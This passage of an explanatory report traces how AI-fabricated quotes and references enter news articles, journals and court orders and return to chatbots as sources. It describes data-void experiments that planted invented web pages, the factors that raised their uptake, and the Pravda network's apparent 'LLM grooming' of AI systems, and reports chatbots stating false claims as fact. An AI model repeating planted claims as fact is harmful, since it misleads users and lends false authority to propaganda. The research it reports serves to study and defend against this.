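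False alarms can't explain most of the result, although some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker and a detector can only infer that AI was used. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT was widely available. In a sample of articles, a rival detector agreed with 98 percent of Pangram's human classifications and 78 percent of its flags. The current share is probably higher. In the opinion pages of three leading national papers, where guest writers account for much of the AI use, the flagged share rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in 2025.

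The team also checked 100 articles from each group by hand and found hallucinated claims in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. At these rates, most articles with false or unsupported claims would still be human-written, with about 45 in every 1,000 articles compared with about 21 AI-generated ones. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from only five human-written articles with such claims and leaves out mixed articles. The two groups may also differ in subject and in the resources of the newspapers that published them, so AI may not account for the whole gap.

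Readers seldom learn that AI was involved. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only 7 disclosed it. Newsrooms have a reason not to disclose AI use, because Russell and colleagues cite experiments in which people found news less credible when they knew a machine had written it. A newspaper that discloses its use of AI may therefore be trusted less than one that hides it.

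European law does not fully remove that incentive, because the EU's AI Act exempts text from its disclosure requirement if a person has overseen it. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) reports that 24 of 34 participants in a small study wanted governments to regulate disclosure in news, but warns that detailed labels can backfire. A general label would have done little to help readers of the Poilievre story, since it would not have identified which sentence to doubt.

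### What newsroom rules require

Of the 200 newspapers in the disclosure sample, 186 had no public policy on AI. Twelve allowed its use under certain conditions. Two prohibited it, but the detector had flagged an article from each of them.

Larger newsrooms tend to have rules, and several have tightened them. The Sun-Times's owner now requires its own editors to review supplements it buys from outside. In May 2026, the New York Times reminded freelancers that they must not submit anything generated, modified or enhanced by AI. It told CJR that the reminder was unrelated to the Poilievre error, which one of its senior staff had made. The Australian site Crikey removed a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT in editing them. Its policy forbids this even if the articles contain no mistakes.

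Bans and labels for AI-written text are less useful when AI has only helped with the research. Ars Technica required labels on AI-generated material, but Edwards and his co-author had written their story themselves, and he believed he was quoting a real person's words. Stevis-Gridneff had used AI as a search engine. Mediahuis already required human oversight, and Vandermeersch was the person providing it. Comparing each quotation with the original speech, interview or publication would have caught all three errors, whichever tool had supplied the words.

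## How false references spread through research papers and court rulings

Readers of research papers and court rulings can also mistake a reference for evidence. In medicine, this was happening long before chatbots.

### From hypothesis to fact

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease. By 2007, at least 200 journal articles had said it was likely or certain that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures them. The belief was also guiding research and treatment trials.

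The neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped every citation behind the claim to find out what it rested on. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, started with PubMed, the main index of medical literature, and found 242 English-language papers that discussed the claim. He recorded each statement about it and the papers cited in support. He then drew a network with each paper as a point and each of the 675 citations as an arrow. He marked which papers contained experimental data on the claim, and whether each citation supported it, criticised it or was neutral.

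Four heavily cited papers had data that supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres.

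Greenberg describes three ways in which the claim became accepted anyway:

- **Citation bias.** The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these data, and the six critical papers received 6 percent. Authors were avoiding the results rather than the people, because two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones.
- **Amplification.** Authors increasingly cited reviews and other papers that had no data on the claim. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95 percent of all the chains of citations in the network.
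- **Invention.** Authors created facts through citation alone. One paper had suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the muscle. A later paper cited it for the flat statement that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations for this idea about timing, nine led to papers that did not discuss timing at all.

Some authors also reversed the meaning of what they cited. One study had found neither beta amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and found it in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited that study as confirmation.

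By 2007 there were 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones. Greenberg also counted complete chains of citations and found 220,553 supportive and 28 critical. The chain counts exaggerate the imbalance because one citation can belong to many chains. If ten papers cite a review that cites ten others, those 20 citations create 100 two-step chains.

In a simulation, Greenberg added the missing critical citations wherever an author had made a supportive claim. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the network's authorities. This is good evidence that selective citation had kept them obscure, but it does not show that the claim is false, because the ranking is based on citations, not the quality of the experiments. Greenberg studied only one claim, so his results cannot show how common such distortions are. He also found the same distortions in funded grant proposals obtained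 from the US National Institutes of Health, where applicants had sometimes used them to justify their requests for money.

### A reference to nothing

The papers in Greenberg's network all existed, but Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired statistics professor in the Netherlands, found a cited paper that did not. As Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) recount in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, he was reading the author guidelines for an Elsevier journal when he noticed a reference to "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer and two others. Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. The journal it named did not exist either, according to Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017), yet almost 400 publications had cited the article.

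Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, blames sloppy writing and quality control, and possibly a software bug. Many authors may have left the sample in their reference list. The phantom article probably misled few people, because it had no findings that anyone could cite. But authors, reviewers and editors missed it in hundreds of publications, so they would probably have missed a convincing false reference too. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes another phantom reference with 43 citations in Google Scholar and argues that such references existed before language models.

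### Three estimates of the current scale

Three large studies from 2026 have tried to measure how many fabricated references the research literature now contains.

The first is *Fabricated citations*, a letter in the medical journal The Lancet by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and their colleagues (2026). They examined almost 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, checking only references with a PubMed number, which identifies one article in the PubMed index. Their software looked up each number and compared the article's title with the title in the reference. If the two did not match, it filtered out formatting problems, partly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and searched four databases for the cited title. It classed a reference as fabricated only if none of the databases contained that title.

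The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries without seeing the software's results, and the team calculated that 91 percent of the references the software flagged as fabricated really were. The other 9 percent would amount to about 360 false alarms, or about 1.5 per 10,000 papers if spread evenly over all the papers. That is too few to explain the rise in apparent fabrications from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 in early 2026. Removing the false alarms would make the proportional increase larger, because they would account for a larger share of the 2023 figure.

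The second estimate comes from *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), published in the journal Nature. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software. They took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The software ranked the publications by how many serious problems their references had and how closely those problems resembled errors in 20,000 papers that Grounded AI had generated with language models. Nature's journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand.

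The journalists found that 65 publications contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22 others, the references were genuine, and in 13 the journalists couldn't tell, for instance because a reference named a regional journal in another language. If 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference.

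Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the third estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers, which host papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. Some real references never match, because a title is garbled or a work is missing from the databases. The researchers therefore measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before ChatGPT and attributed the excess to AI, without labeling individual references as fabricated. They estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

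| Study | Literature | What counts | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers | References with a PubMed number whose title is in none of four databases | 1 paper in 458 |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects | References that journalists could not find by hand | About 1 publication in 62 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three preprint servers and PubMed Central | Unmatched titles above the level before ChatGPT | 146,932 references |

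### Why the estimates differ

The 146,932 and the 110,000 are similar only by coincidence, since the first is a number of references in four collections and the second is a number of publications in the whole literature.

Nature's rate for 2025 is about seven times as high as the Lancet's, probably partly because the Lancet team checked only references with a PubMed number. An invented article has no such number, so the audit could catch it only if a person or software had attached another article's number to it. Many invented references must have gone unexamined among the 23 percent that the team excluded, most of which were to websites, books and reports. Nature also covered fields outside medicine. Its rate may still be too low for its own sample, because nobody manually checked a few hundred other publications that carried some risk.

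The gap between the Lancet audit and Zhao's study is wider, even for the same archive. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central were hallucinated in August 2025. The Lancet figures for the end of that year work out at about 0.013 percent of the references checked, roughly a twentieth of that rate. Topaz and colleagues never measured how many fabrications their software missed, so their figure is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues may have overcounted, because they assume that the share of unmatched references would have stayed level without chatbots. If authors had started citing more obscure works, or databases were slower to add recent ones, some of the excess unmatched references would be to real works.

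Both methods also miss certain errors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, includes a reference that has a real title and venue but lists authors who had nothing to do with the paper. A search for the title alone would not catch the error. Zhao and colleagues also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. The phantom article on scientific writing would easily pass that test, which treats citations as evidence that a paper exists, because hundreds of papers had mistakenly cited it.

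Smaller studies have also found that the problem has grown. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference. The computing education audit confirmed only 30 cases from 464 candidates, all of them in the newest papers.

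### What peer review catches

Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained unmatched references, and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained. But Grounded AI's chief executive told Nature that his software flags about ten times as many suspicious references in submitted manuscripts as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop most of them before publication.

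Both can be true, because the preprint comparison includes only papers that a journal eventually published, not those that editors rejected because of their references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Nature that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January for this reason. Journals may therefore be fairly good at turning away papers full of false references, but poor at removing one or two from a paper they accept. The latter matters because Zhao and colleagues found most of the growth in papers where only a small share of the references were unmatched.

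Even one invented reference can affect the conclusions of a review article. According to Naddaf and Quill, the ethicists Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik argue that citing nonexistent work in a review amounts to fabricating data if the references directly support the findings, because the cited studies are the review's evidence.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show how information gets into language models. Her team posted two blog entries and two preprints about it in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

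*Bixonimania* (2024), a preprint posted on 6 May, contains obvious jokes. It describes "fifty made-up individuals" sitting under a blue lamp until their eyelids turn pink. It lists funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery", and the lead author's name means roughly "the lying loser". Three of its nine references have bixonimania, the made-up condition, in their titles, so they must be invented too.

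Chatbots soon described the condition as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. If Smithsonian's dates are right, neither could have relied on the preprint of 6 May, so they probably used the blog posts or the other preprint. Some of these answers came from direct questions about bixonimania. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light.

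In November 2024, the medical journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in northern India. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) wrote that bixonimania was "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure", and that research into the mechanism was under way. They cited the preprint of 6 May.

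The hoax had been more cautious than the sentence in Cureus. Its abstract called the link to blue light a hypothesis and recommended further research, but did not mention any in progress. The Cureus sentence comes right after an argument that long hours at a screen make dark circles worse, so the invented disease seemed to be outside support for the paper's own finding, although the paper's measurements did not depend on it.

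Cureus's editor-in-chief retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication. AI Central's *Bixonimania* reports that Nature had contacted the journal. *Retraction* (2026) states that the editors lost confidence in the work because it contained three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision. Eleven days after the retraction, the preprint server withdrew the hoax, still credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024).

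The authors cited the preprint and presented its invented disease as real, and the journal's checks did not stop them. Nobody has shown that AI led them to the preprint. AI Central reports that Osmanovic Thunström blames researchers who compile citations with AI tools and don't check them. In her interview, she infers a growing reliance on AI from the general rise in fake references, but that rise is weak evidence about this one paper.

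The reference doesn't show whether a chatbot supplied it. It gives the preprint's title and correct web address, unlike the garbled references that models tend to produce from memory. A chatbot with web search could have found the preprint, but so could a person searching for blue light and dark circles. Someone who read only the abstract would have seen few of the jokes, though the abstract does mention skin types "Q and Z", which don't exist.

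### False citations in judges' orders

A court order that relies on a false reference can decide whether a divorce stands or a law takes effect, and lawyers can cite the order in later cases.

In the US state of Georgia, a woman asked a court to reopen her divorce because she had not been properly notified. The trial judge refused, in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. Her former husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in American courts. When the woman appealed, the lawyer responded with 11 more citations that were invented or irrelevant, and cited one of the invented cases to support a request for legal fees. In June 2025, in *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, sent the case back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500. The judges suspected that AI was involved but did not establish who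 had used it or how.

This is claim laundering in a very direct form, because the judge's signature turned one side's unsupported argument into a ruling.

Two federal judges have confirmed that their staff used AI. In the summer of 2025, Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew a decision in a shareholder lawsuit after a lawyer pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misreported outcomes. The cases it cited were real, so the errors were mostly unsupported citations. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in public education. The state's lawyers had noticed that the order named organisations that were not part of the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

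Neither judge publicly explained the errors until Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to them. In October 2025, Neals replied that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Wingate had initially removed his faulty order from the public record, which made it harder to see what had changed.

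Far more false citations appear in lawyers' filings. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. Large institutions make the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 New York Times report that a leading law firm acknowledged AI hallucinations in a court filing. Earlier that year, a US Justice Department lawyer in North Carolina filed a brief with invented quotations. The plaintiff, who was representing himself, spotted them.

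Courts are better placed than journals to catch false references, because each side has a strong reason to look up the cases the other side cites. That probably explains why so many legal examples have come to light. This advantage shrinks once a judge has adopted a false citation, because the losing side then has to persuade that judge or a higher court to undo an order that may already be in force.

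### Can a false reference prove that someone used AI?

A few people have admitted that false references in their work came from AI. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, found that a paper in a dental journal cited one of his preprints with a changed title, the wrong journal and a faulty identifier. One of the dental paper's authors told Nature that a language model had suggested the corrupted citation. He also said that the team had independently reviewed and verified the references ChatGPT suggested.

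Without an admission or a log, the evidence that AI fabricated the references is statistical. The Lancet audit found fabricated references in 1 in 2,828 papers from 2023 and 1 in 277 from early 2026. Even if AI caused none of the 2023 cases, and the other causes stayed equally common, those causes would explain only about a tenth of the 2026 cases. Something else must explain the rest, and AI is the obvious candidate. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of hallucinated references in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. But Topaz and colleagues also list deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake papers. Paper mills may well use AI, in which case those explanations overlap.

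Strong statistical evidence about thousands of papers is weaker evidence against any one author. Badalova and Mayr (2026) point out in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that neither the Lancet audit nor Zhao's study shows that a language model produced a particular reference. Automated checks can also lead to false accusations. When Badalova and Mayr tried five tools on 71 genuine references, each tool flagged at least 20 as problematic.

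The same problem affects lists of AI errors in court. A lawyer can mistype a case number, copy a bad citation from an old brief or misremember a ruling, and a judge who suspects AI may never find out what caused the error. Critics say these lists have misclassified cases. If a list counts a judge's suspicion as a confirmed hallucination, it drops the judge's caveat, and anyone who cites the list's total overstates what the rulings established.

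## How published errors return to AI systems as sources

Courts can withdraw orders and journals can retract papers that contain false claims, but copies of those claims may already be on the web, where chatbots search for answers and developers collect training data. A chatbot can then repeat a false claim to someone who asks about the subject and cite the court or journal as its source.

### Circular citations on Wikipedia

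Wikipedia had a similar problem long before chatbots. In July 2008, an American student named Dylan Breves edited its article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that people also called the animal the "Brazilian aardvark". He had made the name up as a joke and gave no source. As Eric Randall told the story in the New Yorker in 2014, British newspapers and a book from a university press later used the name, and the Wikipedia article came to cite a 2010 story in the Telegraph as evidence for it. Wikipedia editors call this "citogenesis", a word from the web comic xkcd. (A nickname is an unusual case, because it becomes correct if enough people use it.)

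Randall could show where the name came from because Wikipedia keeps a dated copy of every version of an article, and he found no use of the name online before Breves's edit. A chatbot's answer leaves no public history of this kind.

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, shortens the loop. The company's chatbot, Grok, writes the articles, and other chatbots can find them on the web. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times when answering just over a dozen questions. Topics included pay in an Iranian militia and the historian Richard Evans, about whom the model repeated claims the Guardian had already debunked. The model did not cite Grokipedia when the journalists asked about some well-known falsehoods. The test confirms that chatbots use an AI-written encyclopedia as a source, but the Guardian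 asked too few questions to show how often.

### Retrieval and training

Published claims reach AI systems through retrieval and training. In retrieval, a chatbot searches the web for pages to use in its answer. In training, a developer adjusts a model until it predicts an enormous collection of text well. The model can learn to repeat a claim that appears often enough in that text, with no record of the page it came from. The claim usually stays in the model for as long as people use it.

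Errors return much faster through retrieval. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published 56 web pages, each containing a harmless invention on a subject with little or no other coverage. One page explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red, and credited a nonexistent "AeroColor Safety Study 2025". Google indexed the more visible pages within two days. The team waited until day 25, when the chatbots' answers had become fairly stable, to record answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the 56 subjects. The planted page contributed to the answer or appeared in its list of sources in 31 percent of 504 cases. Nearly three-quarters of the answers that used the invented material gave no warning about it.

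The domain mattered most. Pages on a domain more than six years old, with links from other sites, succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for pages on new sites that the team had submitted to Google. Pages on new sites that the team left for search engines to find never succeeded. The old domain helped most with Gemini, which used its pages in 78 percent of answers, compared with 14 percent for the new, submitted sites. ChatGPT used the new sites slightly more often than the old one.

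AI companies publish little about how their systems choose between pages, so researchers have to infer it. In a separate test, Guerra and colleagues compared about 900 relevant pages that ChatGPT had retrieved with about 4,150 it had not. Pages with accurate technical terms or statistics had more than twice the odds of retrieval, and citations in the text raised the odds by about a third. Pages that clearly identified their author, publisher or date had slightly lower odds. These are only correlations, and in the main experiment, adding the favourable features made no detectable difference. A page can also have all these features and still be wrong, since an invented statistic looks like a real one.

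An official report has most of these advantages. A ministry's website is old, many other sites link to it, and its reports are full of figures and footnotes. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested also preferred claims from governments and newspapers. EU DisinfoLab summarises a study of 675 queries in Germany in which Claude, Gemini and Google's AI summaries relied more on government and civil society sources, while ChatGPT and Perplexity mostly used journalism. Both groups could find the invented bridge figure in the sources they prefer, because it appears in a ministry's report and a newspaper. They would find no competing figure, since nobody has counted the bridges. Nobody knows how much an official address helps, because researchers can't ethically test this by planting false pages on a government website.

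Developers judge authority more crudely when they select training text. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's free archive of web pages. The archive holds more than 9.5 petabytes but only a small part of the web, according to *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024). OpenAI's researchers reported in 2020 that, to train GPT-3, they had kept the pages that most resembled a reference collection, which included Wikipedia and books. Training covered Wikipedia about three times, but less than half of the filtered web pages. An error on Wikipedia was therefore more likely to influence GPT-3 than the same error on an ordinary website.

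Some developers also block particular sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes removing sites known for disinformation, including those under EU sanctions. A false claim on the site of a ministry or a journal would pass this filter because the site is not known for disinformation.

### The Pravda network

The sites that Tilde's developers blocked include the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads the sites, and one English-language site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. The non-profit concluded that the network was probably meant for AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

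The best-known test is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and gave ten chatbots three prompts about each. One was a neutral question, one assumed the claim was true, and one was written as if by a "malign actor" trying to generate misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 34 percent of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48 percent and gave no useful answer in 18 percent. Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, but six of the ten chatbots gave reasons when asked why he had.

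Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Misinformation Review. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, asking each question four times per city. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Eight percent of the answers linked to a Pravda site, and most of those treated the claim as unverified or disputed.

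Much of the gap comes from the prompts and the scoring. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to elicit misinformation, some by getting around the chatbots' safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with a caveat. Three of the Harvard study's 13 questions concerned claims that reputable media had widely debunked. The two studies are much closer on how often answers linked to Pravda sites. In NewsGuard's study, 12 percent of answers linked to false stories on those sites, compared with the 8 percent in the Harvard study that linked to any Pravda page. *TildeOpen LLM* repeats NewsGuard's "one-third" in its account of the network without mentioning the prompts designed to elicit misinformation.

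The Harvard study's average also combines very different rates. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims linked to Pravda. Links appeared in 14 of the 160 answers to questions adapted from NewsGuard, and in 20 of the 160 to questions about very specific claims found only in Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. Nearly all the links came from Copilot, so it must have cited the network in up to a third of its answers.

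Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, topics with few good sources. If nobody reputable has written about a supposed laboratory, a search returns only the sites that invented the story. They argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links across all kinds of questions, and that ordinary users are unlikely to ask about such obscure claims.

Their evidence counts against the idea that the network has broadly changed what chatbots say about the war. It does not rule out manipulation, because someone who invents a laboratory creates the data void and fills it at the same time. The paper acknowledges that people can create voids deliberately. Neither study isolated the effect of training, since most of the chatbots could search the web. An answer that links to a recent Pravda story probably came from retrieval.

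Guerra's team needed only one page per subject, so the range of obscure subjects the 3.6 million articles cover may matter more than the number of articles.

### The newest audits

Later audits have produced failure rates from about a sixth to more than two-thirds, depending largely on how much reliable coverage the subject had.

In July 2026, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots on 15 recent claims from Russia, China and Iran, asking a neutral and a leading question about each. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than a page of ordinary search results did, although the AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. The test used no hostile prompts. The claims had also spread widely enough for NewsGuard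 to investigate them, so a chatbot could often find something that contradicted them.

The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that assesses the reliability of news sites, deliberately tested AI models on subjects without mainstream coverage. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of their answers, though many of those answers included a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, or about a fifth of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48 percent, or about a third of all its answers.

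GDI says Russia had not captured the village of Volnoye. When asked whether it had, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral answered the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes a third study, in which Carl Miller and two colleagues at the British think tank Demos drew 50 narratives from ten articles by one sanctioned Russian outlet. Five models gave 3,000 answers. About one in six supported the claims, and another 31 percent used them without mentioning where they came from, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Readers of that second group of answers can't see the claim's source, even if the answer does not endorse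 the claim.

| Study | Subjects | Answers that failed | What counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda claims, including hostile prompts | 34% | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Pravda claims, some widely debunked | 5% | Supporting the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned outlet | 17% | Supporting the claim |
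| NPR, July 2026 | Recent claims that NewsGuard had investigated | About 25% | Anything short of a clear debunk |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 70–71% | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat |

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also reported a high figure, finding state-aligned "propaganda" in 57 percent of chatbot answers (FDD, 2026). The leading sources it counted included Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as well as Pravda. The figure measures which outlets chatbots cite, so even an accurate report from Anadolu would count.

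Blocking known sites may not keep their claims out of AI answers. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, the sites went from appearing in the results for 30 of 34 matched answers to appearing in 1. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but the result is plausible because the Pravda sites mostly republish other people's stories, so other copies remain when those sites are blocked.

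Some of those copies appear on more trusted sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Pravda sites were cited in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts. The Russian affairs site Riddle reports that Viginum, the French agency that first identified the network, documented people systematically inserting such links into Wikipedia. A model could then learn the claim from Wikipedia even if its developer had blocked every Pravda site, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

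### How errors persist

Once a model has learned a false claim from its training data, correcting the original page does not remove it from the model. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is a well-studied example because it is meaningless, so nobody could have arrived at it independently by doing research.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have begun with a digitisation error. In a two-column scientific article from the 1950s, "vegetative" stood beside "electron microscopy", and the software read straight across the gap between the columns. Decades later, the phrase appeared in papers by Iranian scientists, perhaps through a separate mistake. Gizmodo explains that the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique.

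By early 2025, nearly two dozen articles contained the phrase, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. The senior author of one was an editor at the publisher Elsevier, which at first told Retraction Watch it was "content" with the wording.

Researchers in Australia then gave language models snippets of the original papers to continue. They report on the website of their research centre, ADM+S, that GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error probably entered the training data after those two models were trained and before GPT-3 was. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that it probably came through Common Crawl, which many companies use. The researchers also found the error in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, released about four years after GPT-3.

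This is good evidence that several models learned a phrase created by a printing accident, but weaker evidence that they put it into new papers. The researchers prompted the models with text from the papers that contained the error, so a model could have been reproducing memorised text. Authors may also have copied the phrase from one another, and Retraction Watch treats it as a sign of paper mills.

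Studies of retracted papers suggest that models often miss explicit corrections too. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (2025), Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had other serious problems. They repeated the request 30 times for each paper, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. They also asked the model whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and it answered positively about two-thirds of the time.

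Some of those claims may be true, since a journal can retract a paper for plagiarism or for one bad experiment among several. GPT-4o mini was also a small model and is now old. A current chatbot that searches for a paper may find the page with the retraction notice, but it will miss the notice if it retrieves another copy or a later article that cites the paper. After Cureus retracted its paper on bixonimania, for example, any article that had cited it would still have contained the claim.

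Corrections can spread through the same two routes as errors. After NPR showed the companies the questions their systems had failed in its test, some of those questions soon produced different answers or no AI summary. NPR also describes research by Morgan Wack, at the University of Zurich, and others, which found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data. A famous error is therefore easier to correct than an obscure one. Journalists and researchers have written so much about "vegetative electron microscopy" that a new model may well identify the term as nonsense.

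### Model collapse is a different problem

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described "model collapse" in Nature in 2024. They trained a language model, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare words and unusual facts disappeared first, and after several generations the output became repetitive and then meaningless. People sometimes use the term more broadly, for any harm that AI-written text does to later models.

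Collapse lowers the quality of the whole model and can happen without an institution or a false claim. Laundering affects particular claims and can continue while models improve in every other way. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that collapse did not occur in their experiments when they kept the original human data and added the AI-written text to it. Keeping the human data would not remove the bridge figure, which would be part of that data because it appeared in a report under the ministry's name.

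### Has any claim gone all the way round?

In a complete loop, an AI system would produce a false claim, an institution would publish it, and another AI system would repeat it to a user on that institution's authority. There is good evidence for each step separately. A football match invented by Copilot appeared in a police report, and false references from ChatGPT appeared in a government review. Chatbots have also repeated claims from planted web pages, and models have learned a misprint from scientific papers.

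No well-documented case seems to show a single claim going through all the steps. Grokipedia comes closest, since an AI system writes its articles and other chatbots cite them, but no outside institution gives the claims authority. Bixonimania appeared in chatbot answers and a journal article, but people invented it, and nobody has shown that it reached the journal through a chatbot.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that complete loops are rare. Known AI errors are poor places to look, because a chatbot that searches for Maccabi's match against West Ham will now find news stories about the police's mistake. Chatbots are more likely to repeat errors that nobody has noticed, since those have no such coverage, but researchers don't know to look for them. Researchers could start with the thousands of fabricated references that Topaz and colleagues found in biomedical papers, because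 most of those references have probably had no publicity. Asking chatbots about the claims those references were cited to support would show how many of the references they repeat and which journal they credit.

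## Which provenance practices break the chain

Some provenance practices keep a record attached to a claim as it moves between documents, while others require someone to check the claim before passing it on. American intelligence agencies have unusually detailed rules for keeping such records, most of them written after the agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

### American intelligence rules

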